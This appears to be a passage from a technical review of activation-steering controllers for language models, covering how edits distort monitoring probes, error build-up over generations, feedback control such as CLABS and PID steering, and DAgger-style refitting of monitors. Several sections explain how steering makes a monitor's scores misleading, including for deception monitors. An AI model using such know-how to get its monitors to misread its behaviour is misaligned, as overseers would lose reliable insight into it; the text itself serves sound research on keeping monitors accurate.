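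One example applies a difference-of-means edit to a small hand-built network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One unit in the network fires only if x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ is above zero, which never happens on natural inputs. The class-B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives −1. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which gives +0.5. The unit fires and the network answers A, as intended, but genuine A inputs never activate that unit. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces a third answer, C, when a separate context value rises above 0.75, whereas without the edit C requires a value above 1. A test at lower context values would miss the problem.

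Grant and colleagues judge a divergence's harm by its effect on claims about how the model works, so a divergence they call harmless can still make a monitor's score misleading. If δ has no effect on the later layers but w·δ is not zero, the probe's score changes while the behaviour stays the same. δ may also activate a unit like the one in the example without changing the score, if w·δ is zero. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones, and their examples do not show how common harmful ones are in real language models.

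### YOPO's editor and probe

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, measured how much an edit degrades a probe that reads later in the same forward pass. They wanted a frozen model to answer questions more accurately and to decline when the text it was given doesn't contain the answer. Their system, YOPO, has an editor for the first task and a linear probe for the second. (Luo and colleagues call the editor a "probe", although its job is to change activations.)

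The editor is a small neural network attached at layers 12, 16 and 20 of the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, which have 28 layers. At five positions in the prompt, it replaces the activation r with r + a‖r‖u(r), computing the strength a and the direction u(r) for each input. Luo and colleagues trained it only to improve answers. On αNLI, a dataset of questions about which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations, it raised accuracy from 50.8% to 72.5% on the 1.5B model and from 77.5% to 82.4% on the 7B model.

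Luo and colleagues fitted the probe at layer 18 with the editor off, using the difference-of-means method on prompts with and without enough information. When the editor is on, the probe reads activations that the edits at layers 12 and 16 have already changed. Luo and colleagues tested the probe on complete αNLI items and on versions in which unrelated text replaced both observations. They ran the same test on HellaSwag, a dataset about choosing the right continuation of a passage, which they had not used to fit any part of the system. The table gives the probe's AUROC, including after a repair step they call the map.

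| Model | HellaSwag: editor off | Editor on | After map | αNLI: editor off | Editor on | After map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.919 | 0.836 | 0.888 | 0.962 | 0.913 | 0.944 |
| 3B | 0.922 | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.967 | 0.942 | 0.969 |
| 7B | 0.968 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.986 |

On HellaSwag, the editor lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.083, 0.031 and 0.016, in order of increasing model size. On αNLI, the probe did slightly better on the 7B model with the editor on, so an edit can also make a property easier to read.

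The small losses at 7B may not be typical of large models. On SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions that people labelled as answerable or not, the 7B model's AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.848 at one layer, but only from 0.947 to 0.931 at a layer better suited to the prompt. The loss therefore depends on the layer as well as the size of the model.

Luo and colleagues also tried other ways of changing the model, including LoFiT, which adds a fixed vector to the output of selected attention heads. LoFiT lowered the probe's αNLI AUROC on the 1.5B model from 0.962 to 0.784, a much larger drop than the editor caused. If LoFiT's vectors had reached the probe unchanged, they would have shifted every score equally and left the AUROC unchanged. The loss must therefore come mostly from how the layers between the edit and the probe respond to different inputs, which is the w′·Δ term above.

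### Reconstructing the unedited activation

The map is another small network, which takes the edited activation and tries to reconstruct the unedited one. For each of 1,200 training items, Luo and colleagues ran the model with the editor on and with it off, recorded both activations at the probe's layer, and trained the map M to minimise

‖M(h_on) − h_off‖²

Training the map M takes one extra forward pass per training item and no labels. In use, the model runs once with the editor on, and the original probe scores the mapped activation, M(h_on). The map starts out returning its input unchanged, so it only has to learn the correction. An earlier version that started from random values learned nothing on two of the ten models tested.

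On HellaSwag, the map recovered 63% of the lost AUROC at 1.5B, 54% at 3B and about 80% at 7B. On αNLI at 7B, the editor had improved the score, and the map removed that gain because it targets the unedited activation even when the edited one is easier to read. Across ten models from six families, the editor lowered the αNLI score on nine, and the map recovered more than half of the loss on each of those nine. When refitted for LoFiT, another editor, the map raised the 1.5B score from 0.784 to 0.947. Without refitting, the map trained for YOPO's editor reached only 0.886, so each editor needs its own map.

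Luo and colleagues also scored the whole system on αNLI, counting a response as correct if the model chose the right explanation or declined when it should have. The reported scores are averages over three or four training runs.

| Model | One pass, no map | One pass with map | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.7% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| 3B | 77.7% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| 7B | 87.1% | 86.8% | 86.3% |

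The map helps the two smaller models and makes no clear difference at 7B. The figures don't reflect any uniform shift the edit causes in the scores, because Luo and colleagues set the threshold for declining at the 25th percentile of each test set's own scores. They chose that percentile because a quarter of the items lacked the necessary information. Such a shift would affect a deployed monitor with a fixed threshold.

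A map would be harder to learn for a controller that edits only flagged inputs than for YOPO's editor, which acts on every prompt. In the earlier example with a shift of −1.6, a score of −0.6 could belong to an edited harmful request that started at +1 or to an unedited harmless one. The map would have to use the rest of the activation to tell them apart, and where it couldn't, training on squared error would push its output towards an average of the two. Activation capping makes this worse because it moves every flagged activation to the same position along v. Saving the score before the edit is simpler and loses nothing, as long as the monitor reads at the layer of the edit.

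### Training a classifier on edited activations

A more obvious remedy is to train a classifier on the edited activations. Luo and colleagues reject this in their main text because they expect such a classifier to work only on the dataset it was trained on. In the experiment they cite, they trained the editor itself, or a small set of additional weights called LoRA, to judge whether the prompt contained enough information. On the 7B model, accuracy fell on new datasets by 16 points for the editor and 22 for LoRA, compared with 2 for the linear probe. This doesn't test their expectation, because the judgment was part of the edit, whereas a separate classifier would only read the edited activations.

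The paper's appendices contain direct tests of training on edited activations, with mixed results. On the 1.5B model, small networks trained on labelled, edited αNLI activations scored 0.972 to 0.979 on αNLI, higher than the map. On HellaSwag they scored 0.846 to 0.867, between the uncorrected probe's 0.836 and the map's 0.888. At 3B, a version of the map trained on labels scored 0.932 on HellaSwag, higher than the original probe with the editor off. At 7B, the same approach scored 0.949, below both the map and the uncorrected probe. Another classifier, tested on a slightly different comparison, scored 0.627 at 1.5B, 0.825 at 3B and 0.955 at 7B. Training on edited activations can therefore transfer well, at least on the larger models, though the map was more consistent.

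Editing the activations may not be what limits transfer. A classifier trained on labelled, unedited SQuAD 2.0 activations also did poorly on the RepLiQA dataset, where its accuracy was 64%, compared with 75% for a difference-of-means probe fitted on a third dataset. Each direct test also used labels from only one dataset. It is still unknown whether a classifier trained on edited activations from many datasets would transfer.

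### Reading in a second pass

The most reliable way to keep an edit from affecting the probe's score is to run the model twice, once with the editor on to produce the answer and once with it off to produce the score. Luo and colleagues use this as their reference method. The probe then reads the kind of activation it was fitted on, so it needs no map. The second forward pass doubles the computation when the answer is a single token, as in the αNLI tests. The relative overhead would be smaller for a longer reply, because YOPO decides whether to decline before the reply begins and the second pass only has to cover the prompt. A controller that acts at every token would also need an unedited pass at every token, and its scores would still depend on text that earlier edits had influenced.

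An alternative that takes less computation is to read below the lowest edited layer, where the activations don't yet include any edited vectors. Luo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.905 on αNLI at layer 11, just below the editor, but they suspect that a probe this early detects traces of the replaced text rather than whether the prompt contains enough information. More generally, an early layer may not yet have computed the property that the monitor is meant to detect.

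A second pass and a map both estimate what the activation would have been without the edit. This suits YOPO and monitors for harmful requests, because editing the model can't change whether a passage contains the answer or whether a request is harmful. But a deception monitor is meant to detect the model's own behaviour, which the edit may change. If steering changes whether the model is deceptive, a score from the unedited pass describes how the model would have behaved without steering, while the user receives the steered reply.

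## How errors build up over a generation

An edit can change the text that every later token depends on, so one wrong edit early in a rollout can lead to more wrong decisions later. Theorists first analysed this kind of build-up in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learns to steer a car around a video game track by predicting a person's steering angle from the screen image. The program does almost as well on held-out images of the person's driving as on its training images. But when it drives by itself, it fails three or four times a lap, and more training data doesn't fix this. A small steering error takes the car away from the centre of the road, where the images look unlike most of the training data, so the program steers even worse.

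### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on how much worse a learned policy can do than the expert it imitates. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average chance per step that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert, measured on states from the expert's own runs. The learned policy's expected total cost is then at most T²ε higher than the expert's.

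In the proof, the learner is in the same states as the expert until its first error, so ε describes its chance of making one. Summing those chances over T steps shows that the probability of an error by any given step is at most Tε. The proof assumes the worst case after an error, a cost of 1 at every step. Each of the T steps therefore adds at most Tε to the expected cost, and the total is at most T²ε. If one error did not lead to others, the bound would be Tε.

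Take ε = 0.001 and T = 200, and suppose the learner never recovers from an error. The chance of no error up to step t is 0.999^t, so the expected number of steps at or after the first error is

(1 − 0.999) + (1 − 0.999²) + … + (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) ≈ 19

If errors did not spread, the average would be 0.2. Individual runs differ widely from the average of 19, since 82% contain no error and the other 18% lose about 104 steps each. Doubling the length to 400 steps raises the average to about 71, nearly four times as many. The bound gives 40 for 200 steps, about twice the true figure, because it uses the chance of an error anywhere in the run for every step.

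Quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, gives an example with two buttons, 0 and 1. At each step the learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1. If the last right answer was 0, the right button is the one that matches the picture. If it was 1, the right button is the other one. The expert's last press is always the last right answer, so a learner that copies the expert's rule relies on its own last press. After one mistake, the learner presses the wrong button at every step until a second mistake cancels the first. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a similar problem. For the same ε and T, the formula gives 17.7 expected mistakes.

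The growth is slower when mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues prove that if one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the learner's extra cost is at most uTε. In the example, with u = 5, this bound is 1. But ε now has to be the error rate on the learner's own runs, which their algorithm DAgger keeps low by having the expert label those runs.

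Bagnell suggests treating T as how long one mistake continues to have effects (an effective horizon) instead of the number of decisions. Edits lasted about 32 tokens in the looped models of *Operational Proto-Introspection*. If every error lasted 32 steps, about 6 of the 200 steps would be affected on average, instead of 19.

### From an imitator to a controller

Most of these terms have a counterpart in a controller.

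| | Imitation learning | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the learner observes | The text so far and its activations |
| Action | For example, a steering angle | The edit at this token, or no edit |
| Expert | The person or program to copy | An ideal controller that always picks the right edit |
| Learned policy | The fitted predictor | The fitted monitor and its rule |
| T | Steps in the task | Tokens in the rollout |
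| Data behind ε | The expert's own runs | Runs of the uncontrolled model |

The proof fails for a controller because of the last row. A learner that copies its expert perfectly stays within its training distribution, but even a perfect controller leaves its own at the first edit, because the recordings contain no edits. After that, the error rate measured on the recordings does not apply, even if the edit was right. T²ε is therefore not a valid bound for a controller when ε was measured on the uncontrolled model.

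How much errors build up depends on how often the controller acts. If it edits 1% of tokens, independently of one another, an average of about 113 of 200 decisions come after the first edit. In practice edits cluster, so most harmless rollouts would have none, but if the monitor flags a rollout early, nearly all of it would fall outside the recorded conditions.

Missed detections contribute less to this buildup, because only an edit leads a controller to unfamiliar states, whereas any mistake can do so for an imitator. If the monitor misses the start of a harmful passage, the model continues unedited, and the next reading comes from the distribution the monitor was fitted on. The monitor may well detect the passage a few tokens later.

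The recordings also lack labels for the correct action. BRT-Align's data label text as offensive or not, but not which edit would have worked best, so a low classification error doesn't imply a low chance of choosing a bad edit. These two error rates are more closely related for a controller that adds one fixed vector to flagged tokens, because its only choice is whether to edit.

### How well the recordings cover the new states

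Cloning an expert often works much better than the worst case. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, using 25 recorded runs for each. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, the clone scored 5,349 and the expert scored 5,496. Most of the other results were similarly close.

They explain this by distinguishing three regimes of covariate shift, meaning distribution shift in a predictor's inputs. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data brings ε close to zero and little error builds up. The benchmarks they tested fall in this regime. In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the expert's policy and reaches states that the expert never visits. Error growth of order T²ε is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the expert can give further advice.

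In the middle regime, which they call Goldilocks, some error remains but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner reaches. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. The extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With C = 10 and u = 1, the bound in the running example is 2 instead of 40.

The TCuε part is useful for controllers because its proof works for recordings from any source. If the recordings come from the uncontrolled model, C compares the controlled model's states with the uncontrolled model's, and ε is the chance of a wrong edit on those recordings. If C is moderate, a low ε still limits the damage after an edit.

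But C can be enormous. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some probability, so any text it writes under control is also possible without control. However, the ratio between the text's probabilities with and without control multiplies with each token. If the edits double the probability of each chosen token, C exceeds a million after 20 tokens. For a monitor that reads edited vectors, C is infinite, since *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that no prompt reproduces them exactly. The bound then sets no limit, even though a tiny edit would hardly change a linear probe's score.

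Spencer and colleagues propose correcting the shift by giving more weight to recorded states that the learner visits often. This requires a simulator to find out which states the learner visits, but no new advice from the expert. Developers have such a simulator, since they can run their own model with the controller on. When C is large, though, a few recordings would get nearly all the weight.

### When length stops mattering

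Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead ask how many recorded runs a learner needs, and find that longer tasks do not necessarily require more runs.

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner chooses from a finite set of deterministic policies that includes the expert's. Foster and colleagues train with the logarithmic loss, which is higher the less probability a policy gives to the expert's action. A deterministic policy that disagrees with the expert even once in the recorded runs has infinite loss and is ruled out. With N candidate policies and n recorded runs, the fraction of new runs in which a remaining policy ever disagrees with the expert is probably no more than about log(N)/n, however long the runs are. For a million candidates and 10,000 recorded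 runs, that is about 0.14%.

A run with a disagreement loses at most R, the range of the total payoff, so the expected loss is about R·log(N)/n. If the payoff is a single verdict on the finished run, neither R nor the loss grows with T. If every step has its own payoff of up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T. Using a separate policy for every step, without shared parameters, adds another factor of T. Experts that choose at random can also make the loss grow quadratically when every step has a payoff.

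In experiments with Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, the cloned policy's shortfall stayed the same or shrank slightly as runs got longer. Simplified experiments on text generation gave broadly similar results, though Foster and colleagues call these results more nuanced.

Controllers often meet some of these conditions, since most use one monitor for all tokens and evaluators often give one verdict per reply. But a linear probe with a threshold probably can't represent the ideal controller, and nobody has recordings of an ideal controller to learn from. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a controller fitted on the uncontrolled model. It still suggests that the missing recordings are a bigger obstacle than the length of the replies.

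### Errors with continuous actions

A learner that chooses between two buttons can match the expert exactly at most steps, but one that outputs real numbers, such as a steering angle or an edit vector, will nearly always miss by a little. The total error then depends on whether the system shrinks or magnifies these deviations. If each step multiplies the earlier deviations by 0.9 and adds a new one of size δ, the total never exceeds 10δ. If each step multiplies them by 1.1, a single deviation grows by a factor of about 190 million over 200 steps.

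Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that imitation can make deviations grow exponentially even in a system where they would fade by themselves. They construct two systems, each with its own expert. In each system, deviations fade both when nobody acts and when the matching expert does. But each expert's policy would make the other system unstable, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. A learner that imitates well makes one of the systems unstable.

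This limit applies to any method that trains only on the expert's recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy, with or without added noise that doesn't depend on the state. The proof also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions. In a simulation of a hard case, taking no action or random actions caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. For a controller, taking no action means leaving the model unedited, so tests on long rollouts need to include the unedited model as a comparison.

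Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways around the limit. A policy can choose several actions before observing the state again, which roboticists call action chunking, or it can use a diffusion model to choose actions. Simple cloning also works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines chunking and more varied data as remedies, because changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent the growth in error.

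Activation edits meet some of these conditions. They are continuous, and controllers such as RE-Control compute them by following the gradient of a learned function. But developers can run the model to see what an edit does, so the response isn't unknown in the way the proof requires. And a rule that switches on a fixed edit at a threshold isn't smooth. The choice of token also interrupts the build-up. A deviation too small to change the chosen token leaves the text the same, so it can affect later tokens only through attention to the edited vectors. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor rules out exponential growth for a typical language-model controller.

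### Feedback that damps errors

A controller can also correct errors during generation. If one edit has too little effect, the monitor reads a low value at the next token and the controller can edit again. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara et al., 2026) analyses this kind of feedback in a controller called CLABS (Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering).

CLABS has a budget, which is the share of tokens it may edit, and decides at each token whether to add a fixed vector at layer 16. Just before the possible edit, it reads y_t, the activation's position along the steering direction. The reading is in standard deviations from a calibration average, and higher values are closer to the wanted behaviour. The gap to a target level y* is e_t = y* − y_t, and CLABS also keeps a running average ē_t of recent gaps. It edits with probability

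q_t = q₀ + k·e_t + k_i·ē_t

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The proportional gain k sets how strongly it reacts to the current gap, and k_i how strongly it reacts to a persistent one.

To analyse the loop, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that the reading responds linearly to edits:

y_{t+1} = φ·y_t + (1 − φ)·y₀ + g·m_t + noise

Here m_t is 1 if CLABS edits the token and 0 if it doesn't, and y₀ is the level the reading settles at without edits. The persistence φ is the share of the current reading that carries over to the next token, and the steering gain g is the amount one edit adds to the next reading.

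If we leave out the running average and the noise, the gap's deviation from its resting value changes by a factor of φ − g·k with each token. The table uses the illustrative values φ = 0.8 and g = 0.5 and gives each deviation as a multiple of the first.

| Proportional gain k | Multiplier | After 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
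| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −1.20 | 1.44 | −1.73 | 2.07 |

With k = 0.4, the deviations caused by one disturbance add up to 2.5 times the first deviation, compared with 5 times without feedback. This is a short effective horizon in Bagnell's sense, so the total effect of errors grows in proportion to T instead of T².

With k = 4, the controller overcorrects. A reading slightly below the target triggers so much editing that the next reading is above the target by a larger amount, and the swings grow until clipping limits them. If the resting probability is 0.5, clipping starts at a deviation of 0.125 standard deviations. In this example, the controller ends up editing every other token, and the swings stop growing at about 0.14 standard deviations to either side of the target.

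Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the full loop, with the running average, is stable on this model if

0 ≤ φ − g·k < 1 and 0 ≤ g·k_i < (2 − β)(1 + φ − g·k)/β

where β is the weight of the newest gap in the running average. The condition is stricter than necessary. In the example it allows k up to 1.6, but without the running average deviations shrink for any k below 3.6, changing sign at each token once k is above 1.6. CLABS used k = 1 and k_i = β = 0.2, which would satisfy the condition easily if φ and g had the values in the example. To check it for a real model, developers would have to estimate both.

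Stability doesn't mean that the reading reaches the target. The resting gap is

[(1 − φ)(y* − y₀) − g·q₀] / [1 − φ + g(k + k_i)]

With y* = 0.75, y₀ = 0 and q₀ = 0.1, the gap is 0.5 without feedback, 0.25 with k = 0.4, and 0.2 with k_i = 0.2 as well. The running average reduces the gap but can't remove it, because old errors gradually lose weight in the average.

### Calibrating and testing CLABS

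To meet the budget, Eshraghi and colleagues adjusted q₀ on 100 held-out examples with steering switched on. They warn that if q₀ were calibrated on unsteered text, the controller would edit fewer tokens than the budget allows. For example, suppose that in the response model the budget is 50%, with y* = 0.75, y₀ = 0, k = 0.4 and no running average. On unsteered text the average gap is 0.75, which adds 0.3 to the editing probability, so q₀ = 0.2 appears to meet the budget. Once steering is on, the gap shrinks to 0.125 and the controller edits only 25% of tokens, half the budget. In their experiments, which used steered text for calibration, the editing rates on new prompts stayed within 4 percentage points of the budget.

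One experiment tested the parts of CLABS individually on Gemma 2 2B. Each version edited about half the tokens, and a separate classifier scored the text for toxicity. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a language model, so lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

| Version | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 8.4 |
| Constant probability | 0.12 | 9.8 |
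| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current gap only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Feedback doubled the reduction with the same number of edits. Most of the improvement came from reacting to the current gap. The further increase from 0.21 to 0.24 is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.02 across three runs.

The wider tests steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B towards less toxicity, more fear or more sadness. CLABS and a simpler rule that edits the tokens with the lowest readings changed behaviour more than other methods with the same budget of edited tokens. At the smallest budgets, they had two to three times the effect of editing random tokens. For fear and sadness, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of editing every token while editing only about half of them. Fluency also suffered less. On general instructions, with toxicity steering at 80% of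 tokens, Gemma's perplexity rose from 23.0 without edits to 26.5 with CLABS and 39.9 with random edits.

These results support using feedback to control behaviour, but they don't test the linear model, and the replies were at most 256 tokens long. A constant g is a strong assumption because CLABS reads at the layer it edits, before the edit, so earlier edits can affect its readings only through the text. An edit therefore has no effect on the next reading unless it changes the chosen token, in which case the effect may be large.

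Feedback also can't correct an error in the monitor itself. If steered text makes the reading 0.5 standard deviations too high, the controller brings the reading close to the target but leaves the actual behaviour about 0.5 standard deviations short. A higher gain doesn't help, because it only brings the faulty reading closer to the target. Damping therefore protects against disturbances that the monitor reads correctly, but not against the loss of accuracy caused by distribution shift.

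### Feedback across layers

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply similar control theory to the layers of a network instead of its tokens. At each layer j, they calculate r(j), the difference between the average activation on prompts with the wanted behaviour and on prompts without it. Common steering methods add a multiple of this difference. Nguyen and colleagues show that this amounts to proportional control, which leaves a remaining gap if the layers keep disturbing the activations. Their method, PID steering, adds two terms:

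u(j) = K_p·r(j) + K_i·[r(0) + … + r(j−1)] + K_d·[r(j) − r(j−1)]

The middle sum grows while a gap persists, so it can remove an error that proportional control leaves. It can also overshoot, which the last term reduces by reacting to how fast the gap changes. In tests on a randomly initialised network and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, proportional control left a lasting gap. Adding the sum brought the gap close to zero after a large overshoot, and the full method reduced the overshoot. When K_p was small, too large a K_i made results worse until the researchers added a small K_d.

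PID steering computes its vectors in advance from averages over training prompts. It therefore corrects errors common to many prompts but, unlike CLABS, doesn't react to what happens in a particular rollout.

The same study compares vectors computed with and without earlier edits in place, using an existing method called Mean-AcT. The sequential version applies the edits at lower layers before computing the vector for the next layer. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a classifier rated toxic, with the percentage from a language model judge in brackets.

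| | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 4.17 (13.42) | 5.80 (15.00) |
| Mean-AcT | 1.12 (5.20) | 1.78 (6.56) |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68 (3.23) | 1.21 (5.09) |
| PID steering, sequential | 0.51 (2.90) | 0.72 (4.36) |

On both models, computing the vectors on already edited activations reduced toxicity more than the extra PID terms did. The benefit was less consistent for a related method, Linear-AcT. With that method, Gemma's toxicity fell from 5.37% to 4.13% as measured by the judge, but hardly changed as measured by the classifier (0.95% before, 1.00% after).

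## Collecting training data with the controller switched on

Feedback during generation can't correct a monitor that gives wrong readings on steered text, so developers would have to refit the monitor on such text. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), by Ross and colleagues, is the standard method for this kind of problem in imitation learning.

### DAgger step by step

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits its first policy to the recordings.
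2. The current policy performs the task by itself, and the software records every state it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those states. The policy has already acted, so these answers don't change the run.
4. The newly labelled states join the data from all earlier rounds.
5. The learner fits a new policy to the whole collection and returns to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation, which need not be the last one.

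Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game like the one Bagnell describes, where extra recordings of a person's driving didn't help. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never after 15.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy cloned from it often got stuck against obstacles, since the recordings contained no examples of jumping from there. DAgger added such examples, though in early rounds Mario could spend most of a run standing still. Letting the expert make some of the moves during data collection, with its share halving each round, raised the average distance per stage slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030.

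The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program's earlier decisions affected only a small part of its input. The program read words letter by letter and used its guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next. DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The earlier bound uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost, grows only linearly with the number of steps T. But it is useful only if the error rate ε is low on the policy's own runs, which DAgger is meant to ensure.

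Suppose DAgger runs for N rounds, and let ε_N be the error rate of the best single policy on the data from all of them. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. The proof treats each round as a test of the policy fitted to the data so far, using new data from that policy's own runs. With a suitable loss function, the average error over these tests exceeds ε_N by an amount that shrinks towards zero as N grows, which is called the no-regret property. The best of the N policies does at least as well as the average, so its error on its own runs also comes close to ε_N.

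With unlimited runs per round, the theory requires on the order of uT rounds, which is 1,000 for the earlier example with T = 200 and u = 5. If each round has only a few runs, the general bound rises to the order of (uT)² rounds, or a million, although a finer analysis might lower that. The kart needed 15 rounds for laps of about 1,000 steps, so the theoretical number can be far higher than the number needed in practice.

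The guarantee also requires an expert who can label any state the learner reaches. A driver can say where to turn the wheel on an unfamiliar road, but nobody can tell which edit an activation needs by looking at its thousands of entries.

Mistakes also have to be recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of a run, u is close to T and the bound is no better than T²ε. Language models have a limited ability to recover by themselves. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted its answer at a rate of 3.8% while an edit was still pushing it off topic. This rate is low, but the test is stricter than the recoverability condition, which assumes that an ideal controller takes over right after the mistake.

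Finally, a single policy has to fit all the collected data, which a linear probe may not be able to do. In the earlier example with a shift of −1.6, unedited harmful requests scored +1 on average, edited harmful ones −0.6, and harmless ones −1, so no threshold on that score handles all three groups well. If the best policy's error rate on the combined data were 5% instead of 0.1%, the bound in the running example would rise from 1 to 50. The probe might do better if it used other directions in the activations or took the size of recent edits as an extra input.

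A more flexible classifier could fit the combined data better, but the proof would no longer apply. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum, or another method with the no-regret property. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets this requirement, but neural networks such as BRT-Align's value function generally don't.

### The loop for an activation controller

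The following version of DAgger is for a controller whose monitor reads each activation just before any edit to it.

1. Run the uncontrolled model on a set of prompts, record the activation at every token, label the activations, and fit the first monitor.
2. Switch the controller on and generate replies to new prompts.
3. At every token, save the text so far, the activation before the edit, and the edit itself, which is zero if the controller did nothing.
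4. Choose which tokens to label. They should include some unedited tokens, because the monitor's missed detections are among them and because earlier edits may have influenced them.
5. Label the chosen states.
6. Add them to the data from all earlier rounds and refit the monitor.
7. Generate replies with the refitted monitor in charge, and use these to reset the threshold.
8. Return to step 2. After the last round, compare the monitors from all rounds on fresh rollouts that each has controlled, with the uncontrolled model as a baseline, and keep the best.

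Step 6 keeps the unedited recordings because many replies will still need no edits. Nakamura and colleagues similarly found that their robot arm's safety filter did worse without recordings of the ordinary policy. Step 7 is necessary because the refitted monitor edits different tokens, which changes the distribution of scores again.

Most of these steps are routine engineering. Step 5 is the hard one, since no expert can supply the right edit.

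### What to call a steered state

Developers usually have a classifier or a human reviewer who can judge a finished reply, so they label a state by the reply that follows it. After an edit, they could use either the reply the model wrote with the edit or the one it would have written without it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies would turn harmful without edits. The monitor flags 90 of these, along with 45 of the 900 harmless ones. The edits prevent harm in 80 of the 90 and do no damage to the 45 harmless replies. The table shows how many replies count as harmful under each label.

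| | Replies | Harmful without edits | Harmful with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 90 (67%) | 10 (7%) |
| Not flagged | 865 | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |

If developers label each activation by the edited reply, they lose 80 of the 100 positive examples. A monitor refitted on these labels will assign activations like the flagged ones only a 7% chance of leading to harm. If the controller acts when the predicted chance is above 50%, it will no longer act on them, and the harmful replies will return. Clinical risk models have the same problem when doctors act on their warnings.

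Keeping old data, as DAgger does, reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. With equal amounts of edited and unedited data, the flagged activations would have an average harm rate of 37%, still below the 50% threshold. The positive examples that remain are also unrepresentative, because half are cases the monitor missed and half are cases where the edit failed.

The correct label for an activation vector depends on whether the vector is taken before or after the edit. A monitor that decides whether to intervene reads the activation before the edit, so the label should be the outcome without the edit. A value function like BRT-Align's also has to score edited vectors, and the label for those should be the outcome with the edit. BRT-Align's training data lack these labels, but steered rollouts would supply them.

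Developers must also decide whether the controller may act again later in the same reply. If it may not, the labels estimate the uncontrolled value V from states that the controller has reached, whereas if it may, they estimate how the reply will turn out under the current controller. Refitting the value function and using it to choose better edits can bring this second estimate closer to V*, the value under the best possible controller.

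### When an edit is worth making

You need both outcomes to tell whether an edit helps. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compares them for each task, as in this table.

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without** | No difference | Recovery |
| **Succeeds without** | Disruption | No difference |

Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervention then changes the success rate by

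p·r − (1 − p)·d

In the example with 1,000 replies, p is 0.1 and r is 0.8. If disruptions count as much as recoveries, the controller does more harm than good once it disrupts more than 8.9% of the harmless replies.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether an AI agent would fail its task, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out runs. They then let its warnings trigger a retry of the agent's last action or a message to the agent. On the HotPotQA question set, the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the settings. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost between 0 and 4 points. The monitor predicted failures well for both agents, but interruptions reduced MiniMax-M2.1's performance much more.

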